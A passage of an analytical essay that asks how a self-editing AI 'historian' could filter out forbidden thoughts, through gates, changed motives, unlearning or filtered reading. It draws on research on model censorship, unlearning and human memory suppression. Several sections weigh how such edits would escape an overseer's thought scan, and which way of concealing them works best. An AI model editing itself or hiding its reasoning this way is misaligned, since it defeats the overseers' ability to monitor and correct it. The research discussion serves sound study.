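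Looking out for a thought might help keep it active, which may be one reason the thoughts people suppress tend to return. Researchers have begun to measure how well language models can suppress a thought on request.

### An edit made once

The historian would not need a detector if it could remove whatever the forbidden thought depends on and then forget having done so. Mele imagines Ike, a forgetful prankster, who writes in his diary that he was particularly brilliant in class that day. Ike knows this is false but expects to forget that it is. Weeks later he reads the entry and believes it.

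The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a more sinister example. An official destroys the records of her illegal activities and creates false evidence, knowing that she will probably forget doing so. When investigators look into it a year later, she consults the false evidence and sincerely believes she is innocent.

Neither Ike nor the official ever holds two contradictory beliefs at once, and neither has to carry out a trick without noticing it. Their plans rely on what the philosopher Mark Johnston calls autonomous means, processes such as the normal fading of memory that continue without further intention. Sometimes the person need not even forget the plan. An atheist might decide to acquire belief in God because it seems the best bet, succeed, and later conclude that God's grace had worked through a misguided plan.

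These cases are not typical. Self-deception often seems to happen at once, and usually involves inner tension that Ike and the official don't appear to feel. But the historian only needs a method that is possible, and Mele sees no difficulty in the idea that someone could deceive himself as Ike does. Self-editing would make the method faster and more reliable. Ike might remember what he did, and the official has to wait for months, but the historian could immediately erase the harvest returns and its memory of the edit.

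Ike's plan succeeds partly because nothing later reminds him how he really did in class. The historian, however, works in an archive full of evidence. If it erased its memory of the harvest returns, it would come across them again or hear about them from a colleague, and it could then reason about them afresh. It could erase much more, perhaps everything it knows about trade during famines, but then it would be of little use to the archive. Instead, it could use the single edit to install an early-cue detector, which would deal with new evidence as it arrived.

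This combination also helps with a difficulty in the work of Herbert Fingarette, who describes self-deceivers as following a "self-covering" policy. They avoid spelling something out to themselves, and also avoid spelling out that they are avoiding it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks how anyone could follow such a policy without noticing it. A historian that had installed a detector and forgotten about it would have no policy to notice, because part of its mind would just work differently. Nothing in it would have to understand the forbidden thought while blocking it, but the detector would have to be good at distinguishing that thought from similar thoughts.

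### How much harmless thought a filter would stop

An early-cue detector is a classifier that sorts trains of thought into those to stop and those to leave alone. Its recall is the share of forbidden trains of thought that it stops, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless ones that it stops.

Suppose there are 2,000 historians like the one in the archive, and each has 500 trains of thought during a project. Of these 1,000,000 trains of thought, 100 are forbidden, each in a different historian. If every forbidden one gets its historian flagged, each historian has a 0.05 probability of being flagged, as in the earlier calculation. Every historian installs a filter with 99 per cent recall and a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent.

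The filters stop 99 of the 100 forbidden trains of thought and about 1,000 (0.1 per cent) of the 999,900 harmless ones. Harmless trains of thought are so much more common that they make up about 91 per cent of what the filters stop.

More generally, if there are N trains of thought, F of them forbidden, and the filter has recall r and false-positive rate f, then

harmless share of what it stops = f × (N − F) / (f × (N − F) + r × F).

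The false-positive rate would have to be about 0.01 per cent, a tenth of the rate in the example, for the harmless share to fall to half.

A filter that has to act early will probably do worse. A comparison between port tonnages and harvest returns might begin the forbidden line of reasoning, or it might lead to the discovery that a clerk entered the same ship twice. Waiting would make the two easier to distinguish, but the scan might then flag the thought first. Suppose that acting earlier raises the false-positive rate to 1 per cent and leaves recall unchanged. The filters now stop about 10,000 harmless trains of thought along with the 99 forbidden ones, so the harmless share of what they stop rises to 99 per cent.

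These numbers are invented, and nobody knows how accurate a real filter would be. Its accuracy would depend largely on how distinctive the forbidden reasoning is at the start. Historical reasoning about grain seems a difficult case because nearly all of it begins with the same few documents.

### Why the mind errs on the side of breadth

A filter might still be worth having even if 99 out of every 100 thoughts it blocked were harmless. With a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, each historian loses about five harmless thoughts out of 500, roughly the number at which a conscientious historian broke even in the earlier calculation. A historian that cares only about itself would still gain more than it lost.

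The same historian can work out how suspicious a single train of thought must be before it is worth stopping. Let x be the probability that it is forbidden. With the earlier figures, stopping it saves 400 if it is forbidden and loses 2 if it is harmless, so the historian should stop it whenever

x × 400 > (1 − x) × 2.

This is true if x is more than about 1 in 200. If the next flag would mean destruction, a loss of 4,000, the threshold falls to about 1 in 2,000. The filter is broad because one kind of mistake is far worse than the other.

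Mele explains ordinary bias in a similar way. He thinks people need less evidence to accept a claim when wrongly accepting it would do them little harm and wrongly rejecting it would do them a lot. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his example of a CIA officer accused of treason. The officer's parents need little evidence to believe he is innocent, because wrongly believing him guilty would be terrible for them. The agents who work for him need more, even if they also hope he is innocent, because trusting a traitor could endanger them.

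The balance can also shift towards a narrower filter. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Josh loves a particular chocolate and does not want to believe that its makers exploit farmers. If he worked for a fair-trade organisation and could lose his credibility by being wrong, he would take the evidence against his chocolate more seriously. A historian that stood to lose its reputation over missed errors in shipping tables would have a similar reason to choose a narrower filter. Bermúdez objects that lowering the standard of evidence for a belief does not always lead people to deceive themselves. This objection matters less for a thought filter if the historian can set the threshold directly.

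Experience would probably make the filter broader still. The historian receives a flag when the filter misses a forbidden thought, but it can't tell when the filter blocks a harmless one, such as noticing that a clerk entered a ship twice. If the historian adjusts the filter after every mistake it knows about, it will only ever widen the filter. Comparing its work with that of an unfiltered copy could reveal some of the lost thoughts, but the historian would have to remember that it had a filter and want to check it.

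Uncertainty about what the rule forbids widens the margin further. The historian may not know whether the ban also covers the conclusions that officials were merely careless or that exports worsened a famine that drought had started.

With a threshold of 1 in 200, the historian should block any line of thought that has even a 1 per cent chance of falling under the ban. If it can think of 50 lines that each have a 1 per cent chance, it will block them all, although the expected number of banned lines among them is only 0.5. A more accurate detector would not help, because the historian has set it to stop all 50. A clearer rule would help, but an overseer that wants minds to stay well away from a subject has little reason to provide one.

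## Ways to build the filter, and what language models show

A detector only recognises that a forbidden line of thought may be starting. The historian still has to decide what happens next, or find a design that needs no detector. It could build a gate that ends the reasoning at the first cue and leaves the knowledge in place. It could change its motives so that the subject bores or repels it. It could also delete the knowledge that the forbidden thought would need, or avoid acquiring that knowledge by filtering what it reads.

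Language models provide some evidence about all of these except changed motives. But developers installed or caused every filter studied, by training a model to avoid a subject, by removing something it had learned, or through the text they trained it on. The evidence can therefore suggest how a filter would behave once in place and what damage it would do, but not whether a mind would want to install one in itself.

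### A gate at the first cue

A gate acts while the historian is reasoning. When the historian turns from a port's tonnage to the harvest return for the same winter, the detector responds and the gate ends that train of thought. The historian goes back to dating the ledger. It still knows both figures but never compares them.

Because the historian still has the knowledge, the gate has to work every time. If a colleague remarks that the port shipped more grain that winter than the province harvested, the colleague has already made the comparison, so the gate would have to keep the historian from understanding a simple sentence. A gate would also leave traces in the historian's reasoning, where a reviewer would find trains of thought that stop for no apparent reason. Anyone who examined the detector could see which combination of records sets it off.

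At least one language model behaves as though it had a gate. DeepSeek-R1-70B, a version of Meta's Llama 3.3 with further training in reasoning, normally writes out its working before it answers. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) found that on some subjects the model ends this written reasoning as soon as it starts, then apologises and declines to answer. They call this thought suppression.

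Rager and colleagues measured how closely the empty reasoning goes with refusal, using a balanced set of 300 refusals and non-refusals. The reasoning was empty in 96 per cent of the refusals (a recall of 0.96), but only 60 per cent of the responses with empty reasoning were refusals (a precision of 0.60). If the set contained 150 refusals and 150 answers, the reasoning was empty in about 144 of the refusals and 96 of the answers. The responses came from a search for sensitive subjects, so these proportions may not hold in ordinary conversations.

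Some of the answers with empty reasoning were harmless and no more than three sentences long, and may not have needed any reasoning. Others were longer and agreed with the official positions of the Chinese Communist Party. The longer answers are more relevant to the historian, because a gate could stop the historian from reasoning about the famine and still let it recite the drought explanation at length, if it had memorised that explanation. Rager and colleagues think the pattern indicates that the model had memorised approved responses.

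They also tested whether empty reasoning causes refusals. They took 100 harmless requests that the model normally answers and forced it to end its reasoning immediately. The model refused only three, so empty reasoning is more a sign of refusal than its cause. Something else in the model probably responds to the subject and causes both the empty reasoning and the refusal.

The forced closure may still have had some effect. Rager and colleagues measured the difference between the model's preference for "Sorry" and for "Okay" as the first word of its answer. The difference was 3.43 times as large (± 1.21) when they closed the reasoning, which they take as evidence that thought suppression makes refusal more likely. But the ratio supports this only if the model already favoured "Sorry". If it favoured "Okay", a larger difference would mean that it favoured "Okay" even more.

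The forbidden thought may still have started in this model, because the written reasoning is only part of what a model computes. A scan of its activations might show that it had recognised the subject and recalled a good deal about it. The same scan could expose a historian whose gate only kept its written notes blank. Rager and colleagues cannot tell whether the developers trained the model to refuse a given subject or the refusal generalised from other training. The intention is clear in some models, such as the open-source Tulu-3-8B, whose published safety training covers 36 topics, including some as mild as requests for the model's personal preferences.

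Gates in language models may also be as broad as the one the historian has an incentive to build. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) asked DeepSeek for travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, and it refused. They suggest that it may have refused because nearby rock inscriptions praise Mao Zedong. If so, a tourist who asked the same question would be denied a harmless answer because of a political association they had probably never heard of.

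### When the reasoning contains what the answer omits

Another study of DeepSeek found something that looks similar to its users but would be useless to the historian. Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, asked the full DeepSeek-R1 model to comment on 646 subjects. The Chinese authorities had suppressed at least one article on each. The researchers could compare the model's answers with its written reasoning.

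Only 12 of the prompts produced neither reasoning nor an answer. Four of these returned an error message and eight an empty reply. In another 72 cases, about 11 per cent, the reasoning contained at least one keyword from the prompt and the answer contained none. Neither problem occurred with 20 comparison subjects, such as the global economy and the death of Queen Elizabeth II.

This is concealment rather than crimestop. A historian that worked this way would still reason from the tonnages to the exports and reach the forbidden conclusion, then write a page about drought. Its readers would not learn the conclusion, but a thought scan would detect it every time.

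Counting keywords is a crude test, since an answer can discuss a subject in other words. So Qiu and colleagues also gave the model's reasoning to DeepSeek-V3, the company's base model, and treated the result as the answer to expect from that reasoning. The real answers often lacked words such as "objective", "data", "government" and "transparency" compared with the expected ones. On broad themes, they more often contained words like "innovation" and "enhance", which are common in the *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper. The comparison is imperfect because V3 may have its own biases.

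The results for historical subjects are harder to interpret. The keywords disappeared from the answers to roughly a quarter of these prompts, yet the real answers resembled the expected ones fairly closely. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the reasoning may already have drifted from the prompt. That would be closer to crimestop, because the model would have changed the subject before its reasoning contained anything to leave out of the answer. But the group contained only 19 prompts, and the researchers mention filtering in the base model as another possible explanation.

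The two studies do not contradict each other, because they used different prompts and different versions of the model. The smaller version may also have stricter filters. If an overseer punished only what the historian published, this would lead to concealment. Punishing readable reasoning might produce a gate, or might only make the reasoning harder to read.

### A motive that keeps the mind away

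The historian could edit what it finds interesting instead of how it reasons, for instance by giving itself the distaste for port records suggested earlier. It would then not care to begin the reasoning, so nothing would have to interrupt it.

Suppose the historian always chooses the task that appeals to it most. Comparing port records with harvest returns has an appeal of 10, and its next choice, indexing parish registers, has an appeal of 7. If an edit lowers the 10 to 4, the historian will index the registers instead. But if the director of the archive asks for a report on the port, and this adds 5 to the appeal of the comparison, the total rises to 9 and the historian makes the comparison that the edit was meant to prevent.

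The historian could lower the subject's appeal to −20, so that no ordinary request would be enough. The subject would then repel it so strongly that it could not open a ledger, and it would have to explain this to the director. A milder edit would interfere less with the historian's work, but a strong enough request could overcome it.

Even extreme boredom might come too late, like the shift in Ann's attention. If a colleague mentions the two figures together, the historian may see what they imply before it loses interest.

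On the other hand, a changed motive could be hard for anyone else to detect. No single train of thought would stop abruptly. The historian would have other things to do and could sincerely say that it found port records tedious. The pattern would emerge only when somebody noticed that an expert on famine had not asked for a port ledger in ten years. Strong disgust would be easier to detect, because an overseer might wonder why grain exports disgusted a historian.

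Refusals by language models are poor evidence about this design, because a model can refuse a question without any distaste for the subject. They do not show whether an edit could make a mind bored by one country's grain exports while leaving it curious about everything else.

### Deleting the knowledge

If the historian no longer knew the harvest returns or the tonnages, it would have nothing to compare. For language models, the nearest equivalent is machine unlearning, which tries to remove particular data or knowledge from a model after training. Developers use it to remove personal information, copyrighted text and dangerous knowledge. *Unlearning Isn't Invisible* (Chen, Pal and colleagues, 2025) describes the ideal method as removing the unwanted data and retraining the model from scratch. That is too expensive for large models, so developers use approximate methods that adjust the existing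 model.

These methods need two collections of text: a forget set, which represents what the model should lose, and a retain set, which represents what it should keep. Further training then tries to minimise

forget loss + γ × retain loss.

The forget loss is high when the model still shows the unwanted knowledge, and the retain loss is high when it does badly on the material it should keep. A larger γ protects the retained material more but weakens the forgetting.

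Methods differ mainly in how they define the forget loss. One, called RMU, uses

forget loss = average of ‖M(x) − c × v‖² over the passages x in the forget set.

Here M(x) is the list of numbers that represents passage x at a middle layer of the model, v is a fixed list of random numbers, and c sets its scale. Reducing this loss pushes every unwanted passage towards the same meaningless internal state. Another method, NPO, treats the unwanted passages as examples of bad answers and trains the model to make them less probable.

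The historian's forget set would contain the harvest returns and port records it has read. Its retain set would have to represent the rest of its scholarship. After an edit like RMU, a sentence about grain leaving the port would produce noise instead of a thought. The historian would forget the two figures, and might also fail to understand them if it saw them again. That would help because an archive is full of reminders.

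The result might be easy to notice. Chen and colleagues show that when asked about a plague attack, the large model Yi-34B gave a coherent answer before RMU and a jumble of words afterward, with "answer" recurring throughout. A historian that answered questions about grain this way would soon attract attention. The deletion may also be incomplete, since other researchers have often recovered supposedly forgotten information with a little further training.

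### What else the deletion removes

Deletion also damages knowledge that nobody meant to remove. Ko, Just and colleagues (2025) looked for this damage, which they call knowledge holes, in *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*. A question reveals a hole if it is sensible, the original model answers it well, the altered model answers it badly, and the answer is not in the forget set, the material the developers intended the model to forget.

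They tested four unlearning methods on two fairly small models. For three of the methods, the forget set was 50 harmful samples on subjects such as weapons and drug abuse. For the fourth, RMU, it came from a collection of biology texts. They then generated harmless questions around keywords from the forget sets. For example, if a forbidden passage explained how to mix two chemicals into a bomb, a neighbouring question might be about mixing ingredients in cooking. Another language model graded the answers from 1 to 10.

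Before unlearning, none of the models' answers to these neighbouring questions received the lowest grade; afterwards, between 31.7 and 75.2 per cent did, depending on the method. The model altered with RMU could not coherently explain how virology relates to medicine and molecular biology, which a doctor or student might well want to know and which would not help anyone build a weapon.

The damage barely showed on standard tests. The same RMU model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, dropped only from 58.5 to 57.4 per cent after unlearning, although 45.7 per cent of its answers to neighbouring questions had fallen to the lowest grade. If the historian checked its edit with a general history exam, it might conclude that it had lost almost nothing.

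Ko and colleagues also trained a separate model to search for questions that the altered models would answer badly. Up to 98.7 per cent of the answers to the questions it found received the lowest grade. The researchers rewarded the search model for finding failures and kept only the questions that had produced the worst answers, so this figure does not indicate how often the altered models would fail in ordinary use. But the search did find many questions they answered badly, some of them on subjects with no obvious connection to the forget set.

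In the earlier calculation, the filter did a conscientious historian as much good as harm if it made the historian lose five harmless thoughts. If the historian lost neighbouring knowledge at the lowest rate that Ko and colleagues measured, it would exceed that limit after 16 questions about matters such as freight charges and grain storage. The rate could be very different for a self-editing mind, which might understand its own knowledge better than developers understand a model's. But the historian would have reason to test itself first on the questions closest to what it deleted.

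The damage was hard to repair. When Ko and colleagues retrained one altered model on the questions it had failed, none of its answers to the neighbouring questions still received the lowest grade. But harmful content returned in 10 per cent of the tested responses with one form of retraining and in 90 per cent with another. They also went back to the original model, added some of the failed questions to the retain set, and repeated the unlearning. Each round of this protected some knowledge but damaged other knowledge. Over three rounds, the share of neighbouring questions with the lowest grade went from 38.5 per cent to 8.1, then up to 65.2, then down to 27.6.

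The historian would therefore do better to predict the damage before deleting anything. *PreUnlearn* (2026) tries to do this for language models. It separates the intended loss from damage to the same field and damage to unrelated fields, and looks for features of the data that predict each one before unlearning begins. For the historian, the intended loss would be the famine exports, the same field might be the grain trade in general, and an unrelated field might be the history of church music. A reliable forecast would let the historian reject a bad deletion before making it.

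Models that handle pictures as well as text have knowledge holes too. *Exploring and Bridging Knowledge Holes in Unlearned Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes cases in which an unlearned model answers poorly or refuses when asked a sensible question about a harmless image, although the original model answered correctly. The holes can come from patterns in the text, the images, or how the two combine. A historian that deleted its knowledge of the exports might understand a written description of the harbour but not a photograph of it.

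### How an outsider could detect the deletion

If an overseer cared whether the historian had deleted something, it could probably find out. Chen and colleagues trained simple classifiers to distinguish altered models from the originals, a test on which guessing would be right half the time. Using activations from the last layer, classifiers trained and tested on the same model were right more than 98 per cent of the time for all four models altered with RMU. Many of the test questions had nothing to do with the deleted subject.

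With only the text of the answers, the classifier's accuracy depended on the method and the model. On general-knowledge questions after RMU, it was right 96 per cent of the time for Yi-34B but only 54 per cent of the time, barely better than guessing, for the much smaller Zephyr-7B. After NPO, which changes a model's behaviour more drastically, it was right at least 99 per cent of the time even for Zephyr-7B. A historian might escape notice if the overseer could only read its publications, but a thought scan would give the overseer something more like the activations.

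The classifiers need examples of minds with and without the edit. If the historian were the first of its kind to delete something, the overseer might have nothing to train on. Examples from other kinds of mind would sometimes be enough. A classifier trained on Zephyr-7B recognised RMU about 99 per cent of the time in two other models and 75 per cent in a third. One trained on Llama 3.1 did little better than guessing on every other model.

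The overseer might also learn roughly what was missing. Once Chen and colleagues knew that a model had undergone unlearning, they could tell with more than 70 per cent accuracy whether a question belonged to the forgotten subject, partly from how evenly the model spread its probability over possible next words. By deleting the harvest returns, the historian could reveal which subject it wanted to avoid.

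### Never learning it

The last design filters documents before the historian reads them. A separate process checks each document, removes whatever could lead to the forbidden conclusion, and passes on the rest. The historian then reasons freely about what it receives. This process has an advantage over a gate because it can examine the whole document without time pressure, rather than having to predict where a thought is going before the scan does.

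Developers already filter the text used to train language models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes automated filters that removed or redacted personal data and sexual content from the model's training data, and mentions plans for filters aimed at particular harms. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tests whether filtering can keep a model from learning about biological threats without reducing its general knowledge. Its filter uses a list of suspicious terms to select documents, then runs a trained classifier on only those. This kept the computation used by the classifier to an estimated 0.83 per cent of that needed to train the model.

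A filter of this kind can remove whole documents or only parts of them. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, compared these approaches by trying to keep models from learning medicine. Filtering individual tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads, reduced medical ability as much as filtering documents did, while harming other abilities less. Token filtering also became more effective as models grew. They estimate that with it, their largest models needed about 7,000 times as much computation to learn medicine.

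A document filter would keep the historian from ever seeing the port ledger for the second winter. A token filter would hide only the ledger's tonnages, so the historian could still notice that a clerk had entered the same ship twice, which a broad gate would probably have prevented. But the blank column would show where the sensitive information was, so the process might have to remove the column heading as well.

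The main problem is that the historian has already read the harvest returns and half of the port records. It could combine the designs by deleting what it knows and then filtering what it reads. Or it could restore a copy archived before it studied this famine, if it had one, and start that copy on filtered documents. This would avoid the gaps that deletion leaves, but the historian would lose everything else it had learned since the copy was made.

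Filtering can also fail because facts are connected. Even without the tonnages, the historian might read that the treasury's income from grain doubled during the famine, or that dockworkers went on strike over long hours. To prevent every such inference, the process would have to remove more and more of the country's history. Something also has to read the full documents, and if it is part of the historian, the overseer can scan it too. A simple list of terms would be safe, but it would not recognise the dockworkers' strike as relevant.

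The historian would show few signs of an edit, because nobody would have altered its mind after it had learned something. It would only know less than other historians, and gaps in knowledge are normal. Evidence of the filtering would be in the documents, or in a comparison with a historian that had read them unfiltered.

### Models that learned from censored text

Some language models have learned from text that a government had already filtered. In *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs*, Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt (2025) found that Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages that developers often use for training, contained material from 325 of the 326 websites they looked for, all of which follow Chinese information controls. They then tested seven models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta. The Chinese government had not required any of these models to censor anything.

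Their method relies on Chinese having two sets of characters. Simplified characters are standard in mainland China, where censorship is strict, and traditional characters are standard in Taiwan and Hong Kong, where people have been freer to publish. Ahmed and colleagues sent the models the same requests in both sets, keeping the wording and grammar unchanged. Most of the requests concerned censored subjects or dissidents, and 491 concerned ordinary nouns for comparison.

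When asked about the Uyghurs in simplified characters, ChatGPT described their language, festivals and farming, and mentioned "some tense relations" with Han people, but when asked in traditional characters, it described surveillance, camps and forced indoctrination. On sensitive subjects in general, most of the seven models expressed more opinions in traditional characters and were more neutral in simplified ones. All seven differed between the two scripts on at least one measure.

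The evidence is weaker than this summary suggests. Ahmed and colleagues counted a difference in refusals in either direction as possible evidence of censorship, although most models refused more often in traditional characters. A classifier trained to recognise censored writing gave the expected result for four of the seven models when the requests were in Chinese. Some models also showed differences on the ordinary nouns, which censorship should not affect. Because most developers do not publish their training data, the researchers limit their claims about the cause. Cultural differences between the places that use the two sets of characters could explain some of the results.

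These models have at least some of the knowledge, since ChatGPT produced it in the other characters, but they seem to have learned to say different things in each. A historian that filtered its reading in one language but not another could likewise repeat the drought explanation at home and describe the exports to a foreign visitor.

### Refusal or ignorance

It can be hard to tell from the outside whether a mind is refusing to discuss something or doesn't know about it. Pan and Xu asked nine models, four of them from China, 145 questions about Chinese politics, usually in 100 separate conversations. Asked in Chinese, the models from China refused 10 to 60 per cent of the time, depending on the model, while the others refused 0 to 2.8 per cent of the time.

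Pan and Xu considered whether the difference between Chinese and other models could come from gaps that decades of censorship have left in Chinese training text. If so, asking in English should largely remove it. The models did refuse less often in English, but the effect of language was much smaller than the difference between the two groups. The groups were also much more alike on 30 less sensitive questions, where any general weakness in a model's training should still show.

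Pan and Xu think Chinese companies probably restrict their models on purpose, because the government requires it. China's 2023 rules on generative AI prohibit content that threatens the socialist system or national unity, among other things. ChatGLM, the only Chinese model in the comparison released before the rules took effect, refused least often. But Pan and Xu caution that their study is observational and does not establish that the rules caused the refusals, and ChatGLM's academic origins might explain its lower refusal rate.

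Wrong answers are more ambiguous than refusals. Pan and Xu found that 8 to 22 per cent of responses from the Chinese models were completely inaccurate, compared with 6 to 10 per cent from the other models they checked. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist who had contributed to nuclear weapons technology. The model may have known who he was and been unable to say so, or it may have known almost nothing about him and invented the rest.

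The historian's ignorance could have the same result. If the historian had never read about the exports and somebody asked what caused the famine, it might not say that it didn't know. It would probably blame the drought, as all of its remaining documents do, and sincerely believe that explanation, which is more than the ban requires.

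## What happens when people stop memories on purpose

None of these language models had to keep a thought out by its own effort, but people can try to, and psychologists have measured how this affects their memories. People cannot edit themselves, so the experiments involve suppression rather than a lasting thought filter. They still show what else a mind may lose when it deliberately blocks something.

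### The think/no-think experiment

*Suppressing unwanted memories by executive control* (Anderson and Green, 2001) introduced the method that most later researchers have used. Students learned 40 pairs of words, such as "ordeal" and "roach", until they could recall the second word of at least half the pairs when shown the first.

They then saw the first words one at a time as cues. For some cues, they had to say the second word aloud as quickly as possible. For others, they had to look at the cue for four seconds and keep the second word from coming to mind. A loud beep sounded if they said it by accident. They suppressed each of these words 1, 8 or 16 times. Other pairs did not appear in this phase and served as a baseline.

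Finally, the experimenters told the students that the ban no longer applied and asked them to recall the second word of every pair. The students recalled fewer of the words they had suppressed 16 times, which took about a minute in total for each word, than of the baseline words. The more often they had suppressed a word, the less likely they were to recall it.

Anderson and Green also tested the students with a new cue, "insect r___", to check whether they had only learned to connect "ordeal" with some other thought, which then got in the way. Recall was lower with this cue too, which suggests that "roach" itself had become harder to retrieve.

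Each of the first three experiments had 32 students. In the second, students earned 25 cents for each correct answer, and in the third, the experimenters led them to expect that suppression would improve their memory. Suppression still caused forgetting in both. In a fourth experiment, 16 students recalled the words without saying them, and their memory did not suffer. A historian that hid its conclusion from others would probably remember it just as well.

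The students had studied a list of the cues that called for suppression, so they could react to "ordeal" without first recalling "roach". This resembles the early-cue detector, except that the historian would have to work out its own list. The archive's ban also names the content it forbids. *The effectiveness and adaptiveness of suppressing unwanted thoughts* (Niczyporuk, 2025) describes a theory that such instructions make suppression harder, because people must remember what they are trying not to think about.

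### How firm the effect is

The forgetting is modest. *What Do We Really Know about Cognitive Inhibition?* describes an experiment in which participants recalled 83.2 per cent of the baseline words and 74.9 per cent of the suppressed ones. Similar studies typically find a difference of 6 to 9 percentage points.

Two meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, support a small to moderate effect in healthy people. The larger, *Forgetting as a consequence of retrieval suppression* by Clark, Todorovic and colleagues, covers 500 effects from 120 studies. The other, by Stramaccia, Meyer and colleagues, found an average effect of 0.31 standard deviations when people were tested with the original cues (95 per cent confidence interval 0.16 to 0.45). If scores varied as much as they did in the experiment above, that average effect would be between five and six percentage points.

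Some careful attempts to reproduce this forgetting have found no effect. Bulevich, Roediger and colleagues, in *Failures to find suppression of episodic memories in the think/no-think paradigm*, report three experiments that did not reproduce it. Wiechert, Loewy and colleagues (2023), in *Suppression-induced forgetting*, fixed their method and analysis in advance and tested 150 people by video call. The effect was 0.03 standard deviations with the original cues and 0.06 with new ones. For the original cues, their data were about eight times as likely if there was no effect as if there was one, and for the new cues about six times as likely.

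The online setting may have mattered, since the same team found a significant effect in the laboratory, according to a student thesis by Herholz. Some participants may also not have really tried. Liu, Hulbert and colleagues (2021), in *Task compliance predicts suppression-induced forgetting in a large sample*, found a link between how well people followed the instructions and how much they forgot. But Wiechert and colleagues had already excluded 15 people for poor compliance, so this is unlikely to explain their whole result.

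*Controlling unwanted memories* (2021) announced a replication at several laboratories to address these doubts, and Niczyporuk's review still listed such a project as ongoing in December 2025. For now, the effect seems real but small enough for a single experiment to miss. The evidence is weaker with new cues than with the original ones, so it is less certain that suppression affects the memory itself and not just its link to the original cue.

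### Closer to a gate than a deletion

Brain imaging suggests how people suppress memories. In *Neural Systems Underlying the Suppression of Unwanted Memories* (2004), Anderson, Ochsner and colleagues scanned people during the Think/No-Think task. Control regions in the frontal lobes were more active when participants suppressed a word than when they recalled one, while the hippocampus, which forms and retrieves memories of events, was less active. According to *Everything you ever wanted to know about the Think/No-Think task*, activity in both areas predicted how well a person could forget.

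Anderson and Hanslmayr (2014), in *Neural mechanisms of motivated forgetting*, conclude that the front of the brain reduces activity in the hippocampus to keep the memory from coming back. This is more like a gate than a deletion, because the memory stays in storage and the brain has to interrupt its retrieval every time a cue appears. Participants could still recall about three-quarters of the suppressed words when asked. However, repeated suppression also seems to weaken the memory a little, whereas a gate in the historian could leave both tonnages and harvest returns exactly as they were.

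Such a filter would also let some thoughts through. Unwanted words sometimes come to mind during the task and people have to push them out again, although Niczyporuk reports that this happens less often with practice. While the historian was still learning, a thought scan could flag it for each lapse.

The historian wants to avoid a conclusion it has not yet reached, whereas a student who suppresses "roach" already knows the word. These experiments do not test whether anyone can stop an inference in the same way.

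### The amnesic shadow

If people suppress a memory by reducing activity across the whole hippocampus, they should also have trouble with other memories that depend on the hippocampus at that moment. Hulbert, Henson and Anderson tested this in seven experiments with 381 people (*Inducing amnesia through systemic suppression*, 2016).

Participants learned word pairs and then recalled or suppressed the second words, as in the earlier studies. Between these trials, they occasionally saw a photograph of an object in an unlikely place, such as a peacock in a parking lot, and imagined how it had got there. Before and after each photograph, they judged whether numbers were odd or even, which was meant to keep the tasks separate. The photographs were unrelated to the word pairs, and participants did not know they would be tested on the photographs. Later, they saw each background without its object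 and had to name the missing object.

In the first experiment, participants recalled 42 per cent fewer objects from photographs when they suppressed memories before and after seeing them than when they recalled memories before and after. Someone who would otherwise have remembered 50 objects out of 100 would remember 29. The reduction was 45 per cent in a second experiment, which tested people a day later. When suppression came only before or only after a photograph, the number of objects recalled fell in between. Hulbert and colleagues call this loss an amnesic shadow.

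People had trouble remembering photographs they saw just before suppressing a word, as well as ones they saw just after. Inattention doesn't easily explain the trouble with the earlier photographs, because people had already looked at them when they began to suppress. They also spent about as long on the photographs in every condition.

Difficulty does not seem to be the cause either. When Hulbert and colleagues replaced suppression with a very demanding memory task, there was no shadow. Recalling words might also have improved memory for the nearby photographs, which would make suppression look worse by comparison, so they added a group that rehearsed nonsense words instead. People who had suppressed words remembered reliably fewer objects than this group. The difference between suppression and recall in that experiment was 44 per cent, some of which may still have been a benefit of recall.

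People mainly lost the context. In another experiment, they saw single words or pictures and answered one question about each, either whether it was alive or whether it was pleasant. Suppression did not affect whether they later recognised an item, but it made them worse at remembering which question they had answered about it. A historian with a similar problem might recognise a letter but forget which file it came from.

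These percentages come from the second half of each session, after participants had practised suppressing. The first half showed no shadow, and some of the results were only narrowly statistically significant. The link to the brain is also tentative. In a small imaging experiment, people whose hippocampal activity fell more had a larger shadow, but the average fall in activity was not itself significant.

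A self-editing mind has no hippocampus, so the figures can't be used to estimate how much the historian would forget. But the shadow could have a general cause. If a gate works by briefly shutting down something that many kinds of thought share, it will disrupt all of them. Suppose the historian reads a note about church music just before a port ledger sets off the gate. If the gate briefly halted the historian's memory as well as the comparison of two figures, the historian might lose the note too.

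Unlike the harmless thoughts counted so far, the note would be at risk because of when the historian read it rather than what it was about. Testing the historian on freight charges and grain storage would not reveal the loss.

It would also change the earlier break-even point of five blocked thoughts. If the conscientious historian also lost an unrelated memory worth 2 with each blocked thought, it would lose 30 to save 20.

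Older memories may be at risk too. *Inducing forgetting of unwanted memories through subliminal reactivation* describes an attempt to use the shadow as a treatment. While people suppressed something else, the researchers presented cues to an unpleasant scene without showing the scene itself. Even a fairly remote, neutral cue was enough to make people forget the scene. The historian could therefore damage its memory of something it learned years ago if a document reminded it of that while it was suppressing something else.

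However, the effect depends on the method of blocking. In one of their experiments, Hulbert and colleagues told some participants to stop retrieval directly and others to think of something else. Direct suppression reduced recall of the photographs by 25 per cent, while substitution did not reduce it. This suggests that if the historian can build either kind of gate, it should prefer one that sends it to another subject over one that only halts it.

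### Whether suppressed thoughts come back stronger

In experiments by the psychologist Daniel Wegner, people who had tried for several minutes not to think about a white bear later thought about it more often than people who had not tried to suppress the thought. Niczyporuk notes that many studies have failed to find this rebound, and that in one recent meta-analysis the effect was no longer significant after a correction for signs of publication bias.

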